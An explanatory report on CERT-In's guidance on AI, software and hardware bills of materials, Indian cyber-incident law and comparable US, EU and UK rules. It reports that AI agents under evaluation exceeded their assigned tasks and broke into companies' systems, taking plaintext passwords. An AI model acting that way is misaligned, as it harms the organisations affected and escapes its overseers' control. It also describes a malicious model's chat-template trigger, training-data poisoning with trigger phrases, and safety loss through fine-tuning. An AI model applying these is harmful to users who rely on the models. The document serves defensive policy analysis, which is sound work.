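# CERT-In's AI security advisories and bills of materials for AI systems

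## What CERT-In does and what a bill of materials is

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is India's national agency for dealing with cyber attacks. It also advises organisations on securing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of that advice concerns the bill of materials, a structured, machine-readable list of a product's parts and where they came from. CERT-In published guidelines on bills of materials for AI systems and for hardware in July 2025. In November 2026 it made the AI bill of materials something that auditors check, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*.

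### What a national response team does

CERT-In is India's national computer emergency response team. It collects reports of cyberattacks, helps the affected organisations contain them and warns others who may be vulnerable to the same method. It is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and does this work under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000. Most of what it publishes is advice, but it can also issue legally binding orders.

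In 2025 CERT-In handled more than 2.94 million incidents and issued 1,530 alerts and 65 advisories, according to the Press Information Bureau's *CERT-In* (2026), a government summary of the agency's work. The Bureau did not break the incidents down by type or severity, so the total indicates the agency's workload but not how much harm the incidents caused. CERT-In also oversees response teams for particular sectors, such as CSIRT-Fin for banking, financial services and insurance. It relies largely on private firms for inspections. In 2025 it had 231 approved, or "empanelled", auditors, and they did most of their audits in finance, energy and transport.

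In October 2026, for example, CERT-In warned Indian organisations about AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions on its own. Agents under evaluation had gone beyond their assigned tasks and got into Indian companies' systems, and CERT-In learned of this through voluntary disclosures. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* reports that in one incident the agents obtained crucial passwords because an Indian company had stored them in plain text. A bill of materials would not have revealed that weakness, because it records a system's parts to help find problems that come with them, and does not cover how staff store passwords.

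### The supply chain of an AI system

Most organisations that use AI don't build all of it themselves. They usually start from a base model, an existing model they adapt. Many base models are open-weight, which means their makers publish the weights (the numbers set during training) for anyone to download, most often from the website Hugging Face.

A downloaded model can carry malware. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan by malspark researchers of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. In two of them, the attacker had added a program for controlling Windows computers remotely after the end of the weights. An update on 26 November then changed the model's chat template, a small script that the user's software applies to every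 prompt, so that each reply began with a command to unpack and run the hidden program. Anyone who had downloaded the model earlier had the program without the trigger. Two organisations could therefore hold different files under the same model name, and a list that recorded only the name would not show the difference. Five models in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but a scan can count only the malware it detects.

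The next stage is further training, in which an organisation adapts the base model to its own task with a smaller set of examples. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned training examples were enough to let an attacker manipulate a model's predictions on chosen tasks whenever the input contained a trigger phrase. The survey also cites work by Qi and colleagues, who found that further training weakened a model's safety behaviour even when the training tasks were harmless.

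Datasets have their own suppliers. LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples, went into the image generator Stable Diffusion and many models derived from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that nobody could name all the generators descended from LAION-5B. Deliberate tampering is at least as hard to trace. The cyber agencies of eight countries warn in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* that the size and complexity of datasets can hide poisoned data, especially if someone altered it at the source.

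An AI system includes a great deal of ordinary software besides the model. Each piece has dependencies, which are other components it needs to run, and those have dependencies in turn. To measure the scale, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that organisations use to build and run AI systems. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, the total was 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

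One malicious package among thousands can compromise a system. LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets programs call many different language models, and developers normally download it about 97 million times a month. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from the machines that installed them, according to Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands*. The attackers got in through a compromised component in LiteLLM's build system, so the malicious versions reached users through the official channel.

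Many organisations also rent part of the system, either servers or a complete model that they use over the internet. An intruder may be able to reach these customers by breaking into the provider or by exploiting a flaw in resources that several customers share. A provider can also change a hosted model without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers could not go back to an earlier version and had no public record of the changes.

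Chips are the bottom layer of an AI system. AI systems rely heavily on graphics processing units (GPUs) and other accelerators, and each comes with drivers and firmware, the low-level software that operates the device, which an attacker can exploit. NCSC-NZ regards most hardware risks in AI as the same ones that conventional computing faces, including counterfeit parts.

The model sets AI apart from other software. A skilled reviewer can read a Python library and work out what it will do. Cesarano and Monperrus class model weights separately as "trained artifacts" because nobody can infer their behaviour by reading them this way. A buyer who wants to know whether someone tampered with a model therefore relies much more on records of how its makers produced it, which the newer kinds of bill of materials try to capture.

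### Three kinds of list

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the libraries and other components in a piece of software. CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM* (2025) gives nearly the same definition. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) with 17 partner agencies, including CERT-In. It adds that a component can have subcomponents, which can have their own. An SBOM is mainly used to check a product's components against public records of security flaws. Each known flaw has an identifier, its CVE number, and an organisation with an SBOM can look up whether a newly announced CVE concerns anything it runs.

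An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) covers an AI system's models, datasets, software and computing resources. Agencies agree on its purpose but differ on its scope. CERT-In puts everything used to build, train and deploy a model in one list, from data sources to GPUs. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes cyber agencies from all seven countries, uses the term "SBOM for AI" and treats its entries as additions to those of an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). A company that supplies both Indian and European customers would record many of the same facts under either scheme, but not necessarily in the same document.

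Simply extending the SBOM would not be enough for AI systems, because an inventory of software packages has no natural place for the link between a dataset and the weights trained on it. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAIBOM* that the parts of an AI system are loosely connected and often belong to different parties. One company may own the data, a second may train the model and a third may deploy it. The system also changes whenever someone retrains it.

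A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the physical parts of a device, their makers and their suppliers. CERT-In uses the term more broadly, to include whole items of equipment such as servers, storage and backup power supplies. An Indian HBOM may therefore look more like an asset register than a parts list. CERT-In also describes a cryptographic bill of materials, which records the encryption algorithms, keys, protocols and certificates in a system, and a quantum bill of materials, which is the equivalent for quantum computing devices.

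### From weapons parts to AI models

The bill of materials predates software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces it to engineering drawings from the First World War that listed the parts of weapons. Ford and General Motors relied on structured parts lists in the 1920s and 1930s. In the 1960s IBM designed a database to track the millions of parts in NASA's Apollo programme, and from then on computers could search a bill of materials.

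Software developers first adopted bills of materials mainly to keep track of licences. By 2011 products contained so many third-party modules that a community group released SPDX, a file format for recording each module and its licence terms. The focus shifted to security in March 2018, when the OWASP Foundation released a second format, CycloneDX, to help users find flaws that a product inherits from its components. SPDX and CycloneDX are still the two main formats.

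Also in 2018, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, brought together people from across the software industry to agree on what an SBOM should be, and left the drafting to them. Healthcare organisations and medical device makers ran the first trial to test whether the idea was workable. On 12 May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity, which gave the Department of Commerce 60 days to publish "minimum elements", the fields and practices that every SBOM should include.

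*The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published by the US Department of Commerce in 2021, says that SBOMs "will not solve all software security problems" and describes them as a base for other tools. It sets no new federal requirements and excludes hardware as a subject complex enough to need separate treatment. CISA published a framework for hardware bills of materials (HBOMs) in September 2023.

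AI researchers had meanwhile developed their own documentation. Zhang and colleagues date two proposals to 2018: the model card, which describes a model and its intended uses, and the datasheet, which does the same for a dataset. Both were meant mostly for human readers. CycloneDX added machine-readable fields for models and data in June 2023, and SPDX followed in 2024. The law firm Khaitan & Co notes in *CERT-In's Expanded BOM Guidelines* (2025) that CERT-In's guidelines of October 2024 covered only software. The second version, published nine months later, added AI, hardware, cryptography and quantum devices. The G7 published its own minimum elements for AI in May 2026, and in July CISA and its partners replaced the American text of 2021 with one that applies to all software, including AI.

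### A bank's loan-enquiry assistant

To illustrate the lists, suppose a bank in India wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about loans, such as which documents an applicant has to send. Its engineers download an open-weight model and train it further on past messages from customers. They run the finished model with open-source Python libraries on GPU servers rented from a cloud company. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to use, whether or not it built the system.

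The bank can draw up some of its lists more easily than others. Its engineers control the servers that hold the Python libraries, so they can generate most of the SBOM themselves. For the AIBOM, they know which customer messages they used, but only the model's publisher knows what went into the base model. For the HBOM, they depend on the cloud company, which depends on the firms that made its servers.

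These lists can protect the bank and its customers only if someone can require them. CERT-In recommends that government, public sector and essential services organisations demand an AIBOM whenever they buy an AI system. The bank could include this requirement in its contract with the cloud company, but it has no similar way to require an AIBOM from a publisher who posts a free model online.

The lists also have to be true and complete. CERT-In expects gaps. In a hypothetical scenario in its guidelines, two of the three component suppliers provide no SBOM, and the company that assembles the product has to write the missing ones. Documents can also be false. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that in May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious repository on Hugging Face that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and had copied its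 model card almost word for word. An engineer at the bank who read only the card would have had little reason to suspect the repository.

Someone also has to act on what the lists contain. Suppose the bank had installed LiteLLM 1.82.7. An accurate SBOM would list that version, but the theft would go on until somebody checked it against the public warning, removed the package and replaced every credential on the affected servers. NTIA (2022) wrote that companies with SBOMs quickly found out whether they had log4j, a widely used software component in which researchers had found a severe flaw in late 2021. It named none of those companies and did not say how much longer the others took.

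## What CERT-In can legally require

CERT-In can order organisations to hand over information or take security measures, and anyone who refuses can face prison. It used this power in April 2022 to make organisations report cyber incidents within six hours. Its documents on bills of materials are guidelines, which carry no penalty of their own. However, some lawyers believe CERT-In can enforce the guidelines it issued in June 2026.

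### Section 70B and the 2013 Rules

Lawgist's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team to serve as national agency* reproduces the current text of section 70B of the Information Technology Act. Sub-section (4) lists CERT-In's functions, which include responding to incidents and issuing guidelines and advisories. Sub-section (6) allows CERT-In, to carry out those functions, to "call for information and give direction" to service providers, data centres, companies, intermediaries (businesses such as internet platforms that carry or store other people's data) and "any other person".

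If an attacker tampered with the bank's loan-enquiry assistant, CERT-In could demand to know which base model the bank had used and direct the bank to take the assistant offline. Section 70B does not mention bills of materials, but its wording seems broad enough for CERT-In to demand the bank's AIBOM during such an investigation. The demand would achieve little if the bank had never kept an AIBOM.

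Anyone who withholds the information or disobeys the direction faces up to one year in prison, a fine of up to one crore (10 million) rupees, or both. Older documents give the maximum fine as one lakh (100,000) rupees. Parliament raised it in the Jan Vishwas Act of 2023, and the change took effect on 30 November that year, according to *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023), a memorandum from the IT ministry (MeitY).

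The prison term has caused some confusion, because the main purpose of the Jan Vishwas Act was to replace criminal punishments with civil penalties. *Jan Vishwas Amendment Bill* (2023), a note by the law firm JSA, said the bill would also decriminalise section 70B. The text that Parliament enacted replaced "one lakh" with "one crore" but kept the prison term.

A second Jan Vishwas Act followed in 2026, but TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not list the Information Technology Act among the amended laws. TaxGuru also describes a clause in the 2023 Act that raises fines every three years by 10% of the minimum amount. The first increase for section 70B would have been due on 30 November 2026, but the section sets only a maximum fine, so the clause appears not to affect it.

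Under sub-section (8), a court can take up an offence under section 70B only if an officer authorised by CERT-In makes a complaint. A customer who learned that the bank had ignored a direction could report this to CERT-In but could not start a case under this section.

The detailed rules for how CERT-In works are dated 2013, but the government published them in January 2014. According to the Indian law firm Argus Partners, the rules set up an advisory committee and a review committee, govern how CERT-In collects and discloses information, and require it to run a 24-hour help desk. Rule 12 also requires organisations to report certain cyber attacks. At first they had to do so only "within a reasonable time", according to Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours*.

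The 2013 Rules define incidents and vulnerabilities separately, which affects what organisations have to disclose from their bills of materials. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022) state that nobody has to report a vulnerability unconnected with an incident. If a bank's software bill of materials showed that it was running a library with a known flaw, the bank could fix the flaw without telling CERT-In. It might have to report if someone had already used the flaw to get in.

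### The April 2022 Directions

On 28 April 2022 CERT-In turned "a reasonable time" into six hours. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) took effect 60 days later. They apply to companies, service providers, intermediaries, data centres and government organisations, which have to:

- report any of 20 listed types of incident within six hours
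- keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling period of 180 days
- synchronise their system clocks with government time servers, so that investigators can put events on different machines in order
- name a contact person for CERT-In
- take action or provide information when CERT-In orders it, in the format and by the deadline that CERT-In sets.

Cloud companies and data centres must also keep customer records, including validated names, IP addresses and the reason for hiring the service, for at least five years after a customer leaves. The company that rents GPU servers to the bank must therefore be able to tell CERT-In who rented them. The Directions do not require the company to know who made the servers' parts, and they do not require anyone to keep a bill of materials of any kind.

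CERT-In's May 2022 FAQs explain who has to comply. The term "body corporate" covers firms, sole proprietorships and professional associations as well as companies, so it includes small businesses but not individual citizens. Foreign companies must also report incidents, and those that serve users in India need a contact person even if they have no office there.

CERT-In also used the FAQs to soften the Directions' requirement that organisations keep their logs "within the Indian jurisdiction". In one answer, CERT-In allows them to store logs abroad if they can produce them in a reasonable time, but in the next it tells service providers with users in India to maintain logs in Indian jurisdiction. Relying on the more relaxed answer carries some risk, because CERT-In describes the FAQs as "not a legal document".

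The FAQs also narrow the six-hour deadline. The Directions apply it to every listed incident, but under the FAQs an incident should also be a data breach or leak, be a severe attack on public information infrastructure, be large-scale or frequent, or affect people's safety. Organisations can send what they know within six hours and add the rest later.

### AI incidents and the six-hour clock

The last of the 20 items on the list covers "attacks or malicious/ suspicious activities" affecting systems, servers, software or applications related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. CERT-In explained in the FAQs that it meant attacks intended to make a model malfunction, for instance by feeding it deceptive data.

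This item would cover an incident in which someone slipped poisoned examples into the customer messages the bank used to train its assistant, but not one in which the assistant told a customer to send the wrong document, because nobody attacked anything. The item is less useful when AI is the attacker's tool. An AI agent that breaks into an ordinary payroll server has not affected a system related to AI, so the victim would have to report the incident as unauthorised access or a data breach, which are also on the list.

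A compromised component could fit several items. If the bank had installed the malicious version of LiteLLM, it would have had to report malicious code on its servers and stolen credentials, even if no one had interfered with the model. The bank would not need to decide which item fitted best before reporting.

The reporting period starts when an organisation notices an incident or is told about it, not when the attacker gets in. A company with poor monitoring can therefore go months after a breach without having to report it to CERT-In. The FAQs' only response to this problem is an instruction to adopt reasonable security controls.

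The AI-agent intrusions that CERT-In disclosed in October 2026 exposed this weakness. None of the victims had noticed them, according to *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, an opinion piece in The Quint. The piece concludes that audits should test detection first. It also says that the clock starts "only on noticing", but under the full wording, the victims' six hours would also have begun once somebody told them about the intrusions.

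When an incident involves several companies, any company that notices it has to report it. The bank could not use its contract to pass this duty to the cloud company, and a confidentiality clause would not excuse either company from reporting. The cloud company might notice an intrusion into its servers well before the bank did, and the bank would learn of it in time to protect its customers only if their contract required a prompt warning.

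### Which CERT-In documents are binding

CERT-In publishes several kinds of document, and an organisation that receives one first needs to know whether it is a direction.

| Document | Basis in the Act | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Directions, orders and demands for information | Section 70B(6) | Up to one year in prison, a fine of up to one crore rupees, or both |
| The 2013 Rules | Section 70B(5) | Up to one lakh rupees, plus compensation of up to ten lakh rupees from a company, where no other penalty applies |
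| Guidelines | Section 70B(4)(e) | None |
| Advisories | Section 70B(4)(e) | None |
| FAQs | None | None |

The penalty for breaking the Rules comes from section 45 of the Act, which covers breaches that have no penalty of their own. Until 2023 the section applied to "rules or regulations". The Jan Vishwas Act changed this to "rules, regulations, directions or orders". Parliament could have added guidelines and advisories at the same time but did not.

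Guidelines and advisories appear in the same clause, so the Act does not rank one above the other. Guidelines tend to have more practical effect because they are detailed enough for a buyer to copy into a contract or for an auditor to check compliance against. An advisory is usually a warning about a current threat. Hindustan Times reports that CERT-In's *AI Security Auditing Guidelines* of November 2026 do not state their legal basis, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them.

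Some lawyers think advisories are becoming harder to ignore. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, a commentary on CERT-In's April 2026 advisory about attacks that use advanced AI, accepts that the advisory lacks the statutory force of the Directions. But it argues that regulators treat high-severity advisories as benchmarks, and that CERT-In has required organisations to demonstrate that they followed such advisories. The commentary gives no example, though the argument is plausible because a company attacked after ignoring a specific warning would find it hard to show that its security had been reasonable.

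### The July 2025 guidelines on bills of materials

The guidelines that introduced the AIBOM are voluntary. *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025), an analysis by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, calls them "not legally binding" and their measures "good to have".

Even so, AZB describes the guidelines in the language of both advice and obligation. Government bodies are "encouraged" to obtain bills of materials for the products they buy, and private AI developers are "advised" to create detailed AIBOMs. But the guidelines "require" developers who build AI systems for the public sector to prepare a VEX, a statement on whether known flaws affect the product. Organisations that receive a model from a vendor are "required" to develop their own AIBOM as well as check the vendor's. These verbs are AZB's and may not always match CERT-In's, but mixing them makes it easy to mistake a recommendation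 for a duty.

In a voluntary document, "must" or "required" means that a step is necessary to follow the document. A developer who skips the VEX has not followed the guidelines but has not broken the law. Likewise, the bank would face no penalty under section 70B for failing to keep the internal AIBOM that CERT-In wants it to keep.

The guidelines can become binding on a supplier if a customer writes them into a contract. AZB expects government departments to do this, and their suppliers would then have to provide the lists or risk losing the work. The supplier would owe this duty to its customer, and CERT-In would have no role in enforcing it.

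CERT-In could probably require organisations to keep an AIBOM without a new law. In 2022 it used a direction to impose detailed record-keeping on most of the economy, and an AIBOM direction would be similar. CERT-In would have to connect the direction to one of its functions under sub-section (4), which should not be difficult, since an AIBOM helps investigators identify which systems contain a compromised model. It might also have to defend the direction in court. An Indian virtual private network (VPN) provider sued the government over the 2022 Directions, which required VPN companies to keep customer records.

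### The June 2026 guidelines for technology providers

Lawyers disagree most about CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* (2026), a 12-page document issued on 10 June. It is addressed to equipment manufacturers and technology providers, including software vendors and cloud companies. CERT-In asks them to give their Indian customers, and CERT-In itself, regularly updated bills of materials for hardware, software, cryptography, AI and quantum products. It also asks them to report serious vulnerabilities to it immediately.

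A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that this is a turning point because vendors now have "direct, time-bound, and independently verifiable obligations" that CERT-In itself may enforce, whereas earlier rules dealt mostly with the organisation that suffered the breach. Several headings in the guidelines support this view, including "Specific Obligations", "Actionable Deliverables Required" and "Compliance Verification and Enforcement".

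The text under those headings is much weaker. CERT-In introduces the document as "guidelines / recommendations". Providers are "advised" to maintain good security practices and "should" supply bills of materials, and the deadlines for fixing flaws are "indicative". The guidelines include no penalties. They cite section 70B only to remind providers of the six-hour rule, which already applied to them.

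The part headed "Enforcement" contains no enforcement measures either. It states that "Indian organizations including CERT-In" may test a provider's products and request further documents, such as details of an SBOM. This applies equally to private customers and the agency. A bank has no statutory power to run attack tests on a foreign company's cloud service, and CERT-In cannot grant it that power by issuing a guideline, so the bank would need the provider's agreement.

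The June guidelines lack the features CERT-In uses when it intends to bind people. The 2022 Directions name section 70B(6) in their title, set out what organisations "shall" do and warn of punishment under section 70B(7). The June guidelines also ask providers to report vulnerabilities as soon as they discover them. CERT-In had confirmed in 2022 that reporting a vulnerability on its own was not mandatory, and the guidelines cite no direction that changed this.

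The commentary is right on the narrower point that CERT-In could demand a provider's SBOM under section 70B(6), and that refusing the demand would be an offence. A provider that merely failed to follow the guidelines would not commit that offence. CERT-In also wrote in its FAQs that the Directions do not envisage a standing arrangement for service providers to send it information, and that it would ask case by case when incidents occurred. Collecting regularly updated bills of materials from every provider would be such an arrangement.

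On balance, the guidelines are not enforceable by themselves. Even the Mondaq commentary expects vendor contracts to reflect them "well before enforcement activity formally begins". A provider that wants to sell to Indian banks and government departments may have to comply anyway, because those customers now have a list of things to ask for.

### How CERT-In has enforced its rules

There is little public evidence that CERT-In strictly enforces even its binding rules. Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from requests that the news outlet MediaNama made under the Right to Information Act for information held by public bodies. According to the replies reported in MediaNama's *No details on how many entities have complied with CERT-In's cybersecurity directions* (2023), only 15 entities had reported incidents within six hours. CERT-In did not know how many organisations were complying with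 the Directions overall and had not generally asked them.

Another 1,227 entities registered or updated a contact person between 28 June 2022 and 31 January 2023. MediaNama compared this with the more than 1.4 million active registered companies in India. Since naming a contact takes one email, the low number suggests that many organisations either did not know about the Directions or did not expect consequences.

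The figure of 15 is harder to interpret. It shows that very few reports reached CERT-In on time in the first months of the rule, but it is not a reliable measure of compliance. An organisation with no reportable incident complied without sending anything, and the replies do not show how many organisations had an incident and reported it late or not at all. *Only 15 entities have complied with India's new 6-hour reporting rules* (Dissent, 2023) and other coverage nonetheless treated the figure as a measure of compliance. It is unknown how much of the shortage of timely reports was due to defiance, slow detection or ignorance of the rule.

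CERT-In promised in its FAQs to use the penalties "reasonably" and only when non-compliance was deliberate. This leniency is sensible for a new rule with a very short deadline, but it gives an organisation little reason to hurry if it can plausibly say it had not noticed the incident.

Outsiders can no longer check progress in the same way. On 23 November 2023 the Department of Personnel and Training (2023) amended the schedule of intelligence and security organisations exempt from the Right to Information Act. Fox Mandal's *CERT-In exempted from purview of RTI Act* reports that the amendment added CERT-In as entry 27, and that people can still request information about allegations of corruption or human rights violations. The Wire reported that when asked to explain the exemption, the department replied that the information was of a "secret nature".

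The timing, eight months after the embarrassing replies, looks suspicious, but the department handled the proposal in a file numbered 2021, so the idea may predate MediaNama's request. Either way, a researcher could not use the law that produced the figures for 2023 to find out how many AI incidents organisations had reported on time in 2026, or whether CERT-In had ever filed a complaint against a company that reported late.

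### Plans for an AI law

India has no general AI law that could make bills of materials compulsory. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026) describes a system in which the government issues AI guidelines and relies on existing law to enforce security. Under the IT ministry's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, organisations are expected to do due diligence on the datasets, pre-trained models and cloud providers they use, which is much easier with an AIBOM. CERT-In's auditing guidelines followed the same approach a year later and took their clearest legal force from the 2022 Directions.

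The government has made binding rules for one AI problem, deepfakes. In February 2026 it amended the rules for intermediaries so that services for creating synthetic content must label it and embed permanent metadata for tracing its origin. Intermediaries must also remove unlawful material within three hours of notice, down from 36. Those that fail to comply can lose their "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what their users post. These rules cover what AI systems produce, and a service can label every image correctly without disclosing which model or training data it used.

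*Frontier AI Risk Defence* mentions draft amendments to the intermediary rules that would require compliance with government advisories and clarifications. Depending on the final wording, a platform that hosts AI models for download might then be legally required to follow guidance that is voluntary today. A bank that only downloads a model for its own use would not ordinarily be acting as an intermediary, so the amendments would probably not require it to keep an AIBOM.

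## What national cyber agencies elsewhere can require

CERT-In's counterparts in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom either have narrower powers or leave punishment to another body. Chinese regulators can demand more than CERT-In does, and sooner. Only the EU has a general law that will make software bills of materials compulsory. That requirement starts in December 2027 and applies to companies that sell products. None of these regimes requires an organisation to keep an AIBOM simply because it uses AI.

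### CISA's orders to US government agencies

CISA can issue "binding operational directives" to federal civilian agencies. CISA explains on its website that these do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. They also do not bind private companies.

On 10 June 2026, the day CERT-In published its guidelines for technology providers, CISA issued Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for agencies to fix security flaws. Both CERT-In and CISA were responding to concern that AI helps attackers exploit new flaws sooner. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, depending on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether CISA lists the flaw as already exploited, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the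 attacker would gain. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. Contractors must comply only if their contracts require it, but agencies have to check whether those contracts need changes.

CISA's notice (2026) includes tagging every system exposed to the internet among its key actions. It leaves out keeping a bill of materials, although one would help an agency locate a flawed library within three days.

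Agencies often miss CISA's deadlines. A December 2024 directive gave them until June 2025 to adopt secure settings for their cloud software, but 88 of 102 agencies did not adopt all of the settings in time, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). In February 2026, 78 still had not. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who published these figures, concluded that CISA has no legal power to enforce its directives. CISA could only offer help, send alerts and report late agencies to the White House budget office.

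The same directive required agencies to send CISA an inventory of their cloud tenants, the separate accounts they hold with cloud providers. This list is much simpler than a bill of materials, but ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* (2026) reports that 40 of the 102 agencies had not submitted a full inventory by the deadline. The figure may exaggerate the problem, because an agency that left out one account counts the same as one that sent nothing. Still, agencies that struggle to list their cloud accounts would probably struggle to list the thousands of components in their software.

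### Incident reporting by US companies

CISA currently has little power over private companies. When it finds a flaw in the network of a company that runs critical infrastructure, it "encourages" but does not require the company to fix the flaw, according to its *Responding to Notice of a Subpoena*.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will give CISA more authority. Companies will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA cannot set a six-hour deadline like CERT-In's, because the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents* forbids it to require incident reports earlier than 72 hours after a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

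These duties are not yet in force. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and on 1 October 2026 sent the final version to the White House, which was still reviewing it on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). It would apply to every organisation in 16 critical sectors that is too large to be a small business, and to some smaller ones. At public meetings in June 2026, many participants asked CISA to drop the size test, but CISA did not commit to doing so (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). Finance is one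 of the sectors, so a large American bank would have to report a serious attack on its loan-enquiry assistant, whether it had built the assistant or bought it.

If CISA believed that a company had hidden an incident, it would first ask the company for information. If it got no adequate answer within 72 hours, it could issue a subpoena. If the company ignored the subpoena, CISA could ask the Attorney General to go to court, and the court could punish the company for contempt. CISA could use a subpoena to find out which compromised component let the attacker in, but CIRCIA does not give it a general right to collect bills of materials from companies that have had no incident.

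### What the White House withdrew in January 2026

The US government can also impose conditions on suppliers as a buyer. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) relaxed those conditions on 23 January 2026, when its *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) withdrew a 2022 memorandum, M-22-18, and its companion, M-23-16. Under the old policy, agencies had to obtain a "self-attestation" before using certain software, a standard form in which the producer declared that it followed secure development practices (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome".

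OMB's 2022 memorandum set no general SBOM requirement. It let each agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM, and agencies still have that choice. They may write contracts that require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, OMB advises them to ask for an SBOM of the software actually running.

Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. This inventory can list a chatbot without listing the libraries or model it contains. The agency would need an SBOM or an AIBOM from the supplier to identify those components. Suppliers may now get different requests from different agencies.

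### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates "products with digital elements", which include devices and software. It applies to any manufacturer that sells these products in the EU, wherever it is based, so an Indian company that exports AI software to Germany has to comply.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents that affect a product's security and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and a final report on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. These duties also cover products that were already on the market. Manufacturers must also tell affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience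 Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026).

A manufacturer reports once, through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That team then passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the first team can delay this step in exceptional circumstances for cybersecurity reasons.

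The 24 hours begin when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment, that a reportable event has happened. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that manufacturers do not have to report a serious flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. Indian law is similar on this point.

The SBOM duty takes effect on 11 December 2027, along with most of the Act's other obligations. Manufacturers will have to draw up a machine-readable SBOM that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies", according to the legal text quoted in *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*. Top-level means direct, so a manufacturer could meet this minimum without listing LiteLLM if its product contained LiteLLM only because another library needed it. The requirement also does not mention training data, so an SBOM that satisfies it may fall well short of an AIBOM.

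Manufacturers must show these SBOMs to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products are legal to sell, if the authorities give a reason for asking, but the public will not necessarily see them. The authorities may also collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to study how much Europe depends on particular components. They can share the results only in anonymised and aggregated form, according to *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024), Springlex's copy of the relevant part of the Act. A bank that wants the SBOM of a product it is buying will still have to negotiate for it.

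Market surveillance authorities, not the response teams, enforce the Act (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Article 64 allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main duties, including the reporting duties. However, only the reporting article and a chapter on conformity assessment bodies apply before December 2027. Manufacturers therefore appear to have a legal duty to report now but no risk of a fine under Article 64 until then.

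### The United Kingdom

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the UK's national response team. It publishes advice, including on AI, and helps victims of cyberattacks. It cannot fine companies or order them to hand over a bill of materials.

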